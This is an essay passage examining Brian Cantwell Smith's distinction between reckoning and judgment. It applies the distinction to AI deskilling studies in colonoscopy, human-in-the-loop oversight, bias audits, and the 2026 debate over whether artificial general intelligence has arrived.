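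A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate, but three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the researchers could have missed a modest change.

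These results may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. That recovery wouldn't help a hospital that plans to keep the software, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be using it up to the day it breaks down.

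### Lower expectations

Smith's second fear is that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect only reckoning from each other. This differs from loss of skill, because a doctor who has lost some skill falls short of a standard that her colleagues still hold. When expectations drop, the standard itself changes, and people may not notice that they have lost anything.

If a hospital rated its doctors only by how many polyps they found, the detection rate might go up, but the doctors might also stop asking whether a frail 88-year-old should have a colonoscopy at all. The detection rate wouldn't show that change. The colonoscopy studies therefore provide very little evidence about Smith's fear. Spotting polyps may be closer to reckoning than to judgment. If so, he might have minded doctors losing that skill no more than people losing long division, except that someone still has to check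 the machine.

Mitchell notes that the philosopher Shannon Vallor shares this worry. Vallor asked one of the so-called godfathers of AI how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Anyone who calls such a system superhuman assumes that solving problems quickly is what matters most about being human.

Smith proposed that people use AI for reckoning while strengthening their commitment to judgment, ethics and the world, according to the publisher's summary of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He seems to have thought that people could improve, since in the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he wanted to assess both the kinds of intelligence people have now and those they may be capable of in the future. A school that no longer drills long division could use the time to teach children how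 to weigh conflicting testimony, or it could remove the hour from the timetable.

Pamuk thinks Smith's account starts too late. His fear reminds her of older complaints about technocracy, in which technical calculation replaces political judgment in decisions, a trend that was well underway before machine learning. She wonders whether AI is partly a product of that trend. A welfare office whose caseworkers already just add up points on a form can replace them with software fairly easily. If this is how it happens, admiring machines less won't help much, because the office would have to change the form. Coeckelbergh blames opacity more than admiration. He thinks people go along with AI recommendations because they can't see how the system reached them and the statistics seem beyond dispute.

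### When people judge badly

Pamuk's point that people often fall short of Smith's ideal also weakens the case for always keeping a person in the loop. Hauser similarly notes that racism and sexism existed in people long before they appeared in algorithms, and he wishes Smith had considered what this means for inserting human judgment as a remedy.

Smith partly answers this. Pamuk reports his remark that people who criticize the state of public debate show that they haven't yet forgotten the norms of judgment. An ideal can guide people who often fall short of it. For example, an appeal court can overturn a biased verdict because judges, including those who have given biased verdicts themselves, agree that verdicts should be fair. Smith also defines judgment as fair-minded, so a prejudiced decision is a failure of judgment rather than an argument against it.

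I think this rescues the ideal but not the remedy.

When a hospital keeps a human in the loop, it relies on a particular doctor, who may be tired or prejudiced and fall short of an ideal of good judgment. The hospital needs some way to find out how well she decides.

Hauser adds that algorithms now create part of the reality that people with judgment are supposed to defer to. A loan officer who checks a low credit score against the applicant's life may find that the score has already kept the applicant from getting an apartment and a cheaper loan, so that his finances now look as bad as the score implied.

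People can sometimes do more good by examining what a system measures than by approving its decisions one at a time. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its designers had used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. When the researchers used the records of 49,618 patients to simulate a version based on a direct measure of illness, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A doctor reviewing one recommendation at a time would have had little chance of seeing the problem.

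## Whether artificial general intelligence would change the answer

A hospital keeps a doctor in the loop because it thinks she can contribute something the software can't. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to remove that reason, since the term usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. Smith didn't think the AI of his time was heading toward AGI.

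### What Smith predicted

In the 2019 Scientific American essay, Smith asked whether second-wave AI, helped by faster processors, more data and better algorithms, would reach AGI and so produce "systems equal to or surpassing humans." He answered, "No, it will not." In a sentence that Mitchell quotes, Smith's book extends the prediction beyond machine learning to "any proposals yet advanced for third-wave" AI.

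In the London Review of Books, Taylor discusses Smith's book alongside two of the alternatives to pure machine learning that researchers were then proposing. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wanted to bring back symbolic logic. Judea Pearl had developed diagrams of cause and effect, which help researchers estimate how many smokers would have died of lung cancer if they hadn't smoked. Smith's objection to preregistered world models applies to both. He thought more highly of researchers who tied thinking to a body and its surroundings, but Keer reports that he found this insufficient too. A robot can be in physical contact with the cup it grasps, but a person can also think about a cup she left at home.

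Smith often tied these predictions to the current state of the field. In *Ethics of AI* (2017), he spoke of what people were likely to build "based on anything we currently understand," and in the abstract of a 2019 talk he limited his claims to AI "as currently conceived." As Schrier points out, he did not rule out artificial judgment in principle. He expected people to live with synthetic intelligent creatures "of our own (and ultimately their) design," and he thought computing and AI would probably matter as much as the Scientific Revolution. His work therefore does not support the view that AI is a fad, or that only brains can think.

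His "No" is hard to assess because AGI can mean either performing as well as people at nearly every mental task or having what Smith called judgment. A system might perform that well without having judgment.

### Performance in 2026

As a forecast about performance, "No, it will not" has aged badly.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n<sup>2.25</sup>. Many researchers had expected n<sup>2</sup>, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI agents also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.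 Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in another programming language in 11 days.

These systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, so they descend directly from the AI Smith wrote about. His defenders can't easily reply that the training methods are too new to count, because he explicitly allowed for better algorithms when he posed his question.

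AI still can't do everything that people can. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects one within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). Shane Legg, another founder, puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, as Digg reported in November 2026. Both have spent much of their careers trying to build AGI, which is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat. Smith could still be right that AI of this kind will never cover the whole range of human work, but a hospital or a law firm would be rash to rely on that when planning.

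### Is the inference still shallow?

Smith called second-wave inference shallow, which Schrier takes to mean that the system reaches its answer in just a few logical steps. This was a fair description of a network that labels photographs.

It doesn't fit models that reason in writing before they answer. A network with 100 layers transforms its input 100 times to produce one word. The model then reads that word along with everything before it, so the next word can build on it. After 10,000 words of reasoning, the answer can depend on a chain of up to a million such transformations. Many of them contribute nothing, but a long mathematical proof needs a long chain, and current models can produce one.

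Smith's description is therefore out of date, but his classification doesn't depend on it. He considered first-wave inference deep and still called it reckoning. A model that combines the long arguments of first-wave AI with the fine detail of second-wave AI overcomes a weakness of each, but he would presumably have called it reckoning too, since he never thought a system could achieve judgment just by taking enough steps.

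### What the benchmarks leave out

Smith evidently thought AGI required judgment, because he followed "No, it will not" with an account of what judgment is. A mathematics benchmark can't show whether a system had anything at stake in getting the right answer.

Some of Smith's requirements do affect how a machine behaves, and that behavior has changed. In 2021 Schrier wrote that no existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. He imagined a system that refuses to label a picture "cat" because the cat would then become the main course at dinner. His claim no longer describes what machines do. Chatbots now turn down requests every day and give moral reasons for doing so, and one may well refuse to label the picture if told that the label will decide whether somebody cooks the cat.

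Programming agents also do something that resembles deference to the world. They run their code, read the error message and revise the code, and sometimes they work out that the test was wrong and the code was fine. One could reply on Smith's behalf that the agent defers only to the text it receives, which is just another input, much as the computer in his example deferred to whatever USB stick was in the slot. That reply is weaker now that agents can look for independent evidence when they suspect a faulty test. People also have to find out about the world through their senses.

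Caring is different because there is no agreed way to observe it. Mitchell writes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that, in her view at least, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but don't have any, since they have no self for which anything is at stake. Asking chatbots whether they care doesn't help much, because they learned to write from people who do care about things and would probably produce sentences about caring whether or not they cared themselves.

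Mitchell also quotes Smith's statement that no approach to AI had begun to address how to construct judgment, and says that it "remains true today." She wrote this in February 2026, before the proofs of that autumn, but she already counted gold medals in mathematics as reckoning, so harder mathematics probably wouldn't change her mind. This makes her position consistent, but it also makes it hard to say what would count against it.

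### The case that AGI is already here

The same month, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* recounts that they start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They don't require it to be perfect, since no person is good at everything, or to work the way a brain does, since an intelligent alien might not have a brain like ours.

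Chen and colleagues then consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest level is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level is expert work, such as winning olympiad medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached both levels. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make, and the proofs of autumn 2026 at least begin to meet it.

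Chen and colleagues mainly argue that it is unfair to demand more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person. We judge whether other people understand by listening to them and watching them solve problems, not by looking inside their heads.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments at Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table could pass any typed test. Its makers would store a good reply to every possible message, and the machine would only find the right entry, which nobody would call intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>200</sup> different strings of fifty words and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But even an imaginary table is enough for Maudlin's argument that good output doesn't by itself prove intelligence. He also thinks holding machines to a different standard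 is reasonable. Most shoppers can recognize a piece of fruit at a glance, but a shopper who knew that people had spent years making convincing fakes would want a closer look.

Maudlin is right about the logic, but the table is a poor model of current AI. He says only the people who programmed the table would be intelligent, but when a model proves a conjecture that had been open for 35 years, its programmers did not supply the proof.

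Critics say that language models lack a model of the world, and Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Smith had already written in his 2019 essay that a world model isn't enough, because the world can always turn out not to fit the model's terms.

His best reply to the whole argument, as reconstructed here, would be to concede most of it. He could agree that these systems are general and intelligent in the sense that Chen and colleagues define, and still deny that they have judgment. Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, presumably because it can do only one kind of thing. For Smith, the calculator lacks any relation to the dollars or kilometers that its digits stand for, and a machine could learn many more tasks without acquiring that relation.

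### Definitions that move

This reply raises the suspicion that skeptics will always find something else that machines lack, a charge Pamuk makes in her review of Smith's book. In the 1920s, she writes, fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem solving, adapting to new environments and the capacity to learn. AI now does all of these impressively, and new definitions stress whatever it can't do yet. She also complains that Smith doesn't defend his definition against rivals, which makes it hard to know how to evaluate it.

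The charge is fair against people who said that a machine would be intelligent once it could play chess or write a decent essay, and who changed their minds when it could. It doesn't fit Smith very well. He published his definition before chatbots became widespread, connected it to an ancient Greek idea of practical wisdom, and took the complaint that computers don't give a damn from Haugeland, who died in 2010. None of these ideas could have been a response to ChatGPT, though Smith didn't make this defense himself.

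The defense has a drawback. On Pamuk's account, the abilities that the experts listed in the 1920s were replaced by new definitions once machines began to display them. Smith's definition has not changed, partly because it includes caring, and he provided no test that a machine could pass to show that it cares. Without such a test, the definition could last a long time even if it were wrong.

People who think AGI has arrived can also shift their definitions. Daniel Story pointed out in the comments at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then say that requiring control of a body is biased toward humans, even though humans can control a body. The 2026 blog post *Turing cycles* objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence," and concludes that the bigger problem may be the question itself.

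### Knowing that there is a world

Perhaps a more useful question, which Taylor raised in the London Review of Books, is what a machine can accomplish without whatever Smith thought it lacked. Taylor observed that a computer can play chess better than any human with no concept of chess or even of there being a world. He thought there might be a limit to what such a machine can do, and also that Smith might be asking too much.

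If there is a limit, it is much further away than it looked in 2021. Taylor wrote then that AI had begun to develop organizing theories only in tightly constrained settings such as Go and chess. Mathematics and programming are far larger fields, but like chess, they often have a settled standard of success. OpenAI published a version of the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In Sumner's project, the old program showed what the new one had to do. People had already done what Smith calls registering before the AI began. Driverless taxis are more awkward for his argument, since a city street doesn't come with definitions.

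Hassabis has suggested a more relevant test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Physicists at the time treated gravity as a force, and Einstein replaced this with the curvature of space and time. A machine that did the same would have replaced a registration scheme that didn't do justice to the world, which was Smith's most demanding requirement for judgment.

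If a machine that cares about nothing succeeded, then caring isn't necessary for the work Smith thought required it. His best reply, again a reconstruction, is that the experimenters would have done part of the work by choosing the problem and deciding what counted as an answer, whereas a person with judgment notices that something is wrong without being asked. The experimenters could answer this by giving the system no hint that anything needed replacing. If it still found the flaw, Smith's defenders would have to argue that caring matters for its own sake, or for moral reasons, regardless of what the machine can do without it.

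### Trusting a general system

For someone assigning work, the moral reasons may matter more than the dispute over the word AGI. Schrier notes that, both ethically and legally, being accountable for a decision requires having some stake in its outcome. Chen and colleagues don't claim that present models meet this requirement. According to Will Conner, a critic at Daily Nous, they treat autonomy as relevant to moral responsibility but not as part of intelligence. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers accurately when asked. A hospital could therefore accept that its new system is an AGI in their sense and still have only its own staff to hold responsible.

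Suppose an AI system reads x-rays better than every radiologist a hospital employs. Having a doctor read each one again would probably waste her time, and Smith had no reason to insist on it, since he wanted machines to do the reckoning. But the hospital still has to decide how many healthy people it is willing to frighten with false alarms to find one more cancer. On Smith's view, predicting the consequences of each option better than anyone would still not make the system fit to be trusted with that choice.

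General systems also make such choices easier to miss. With a narrow x-ray network, the hospital has to set a threshold, so somebody has a chance to notice the decision. A general system told to "run the screening program" can choose the threshold itself, along with whom to invite, how to word the letters and when to stop calling people who don't answer. The staff would have to identify these decisions before handing over the job, and choose which ones to keep for themselves.
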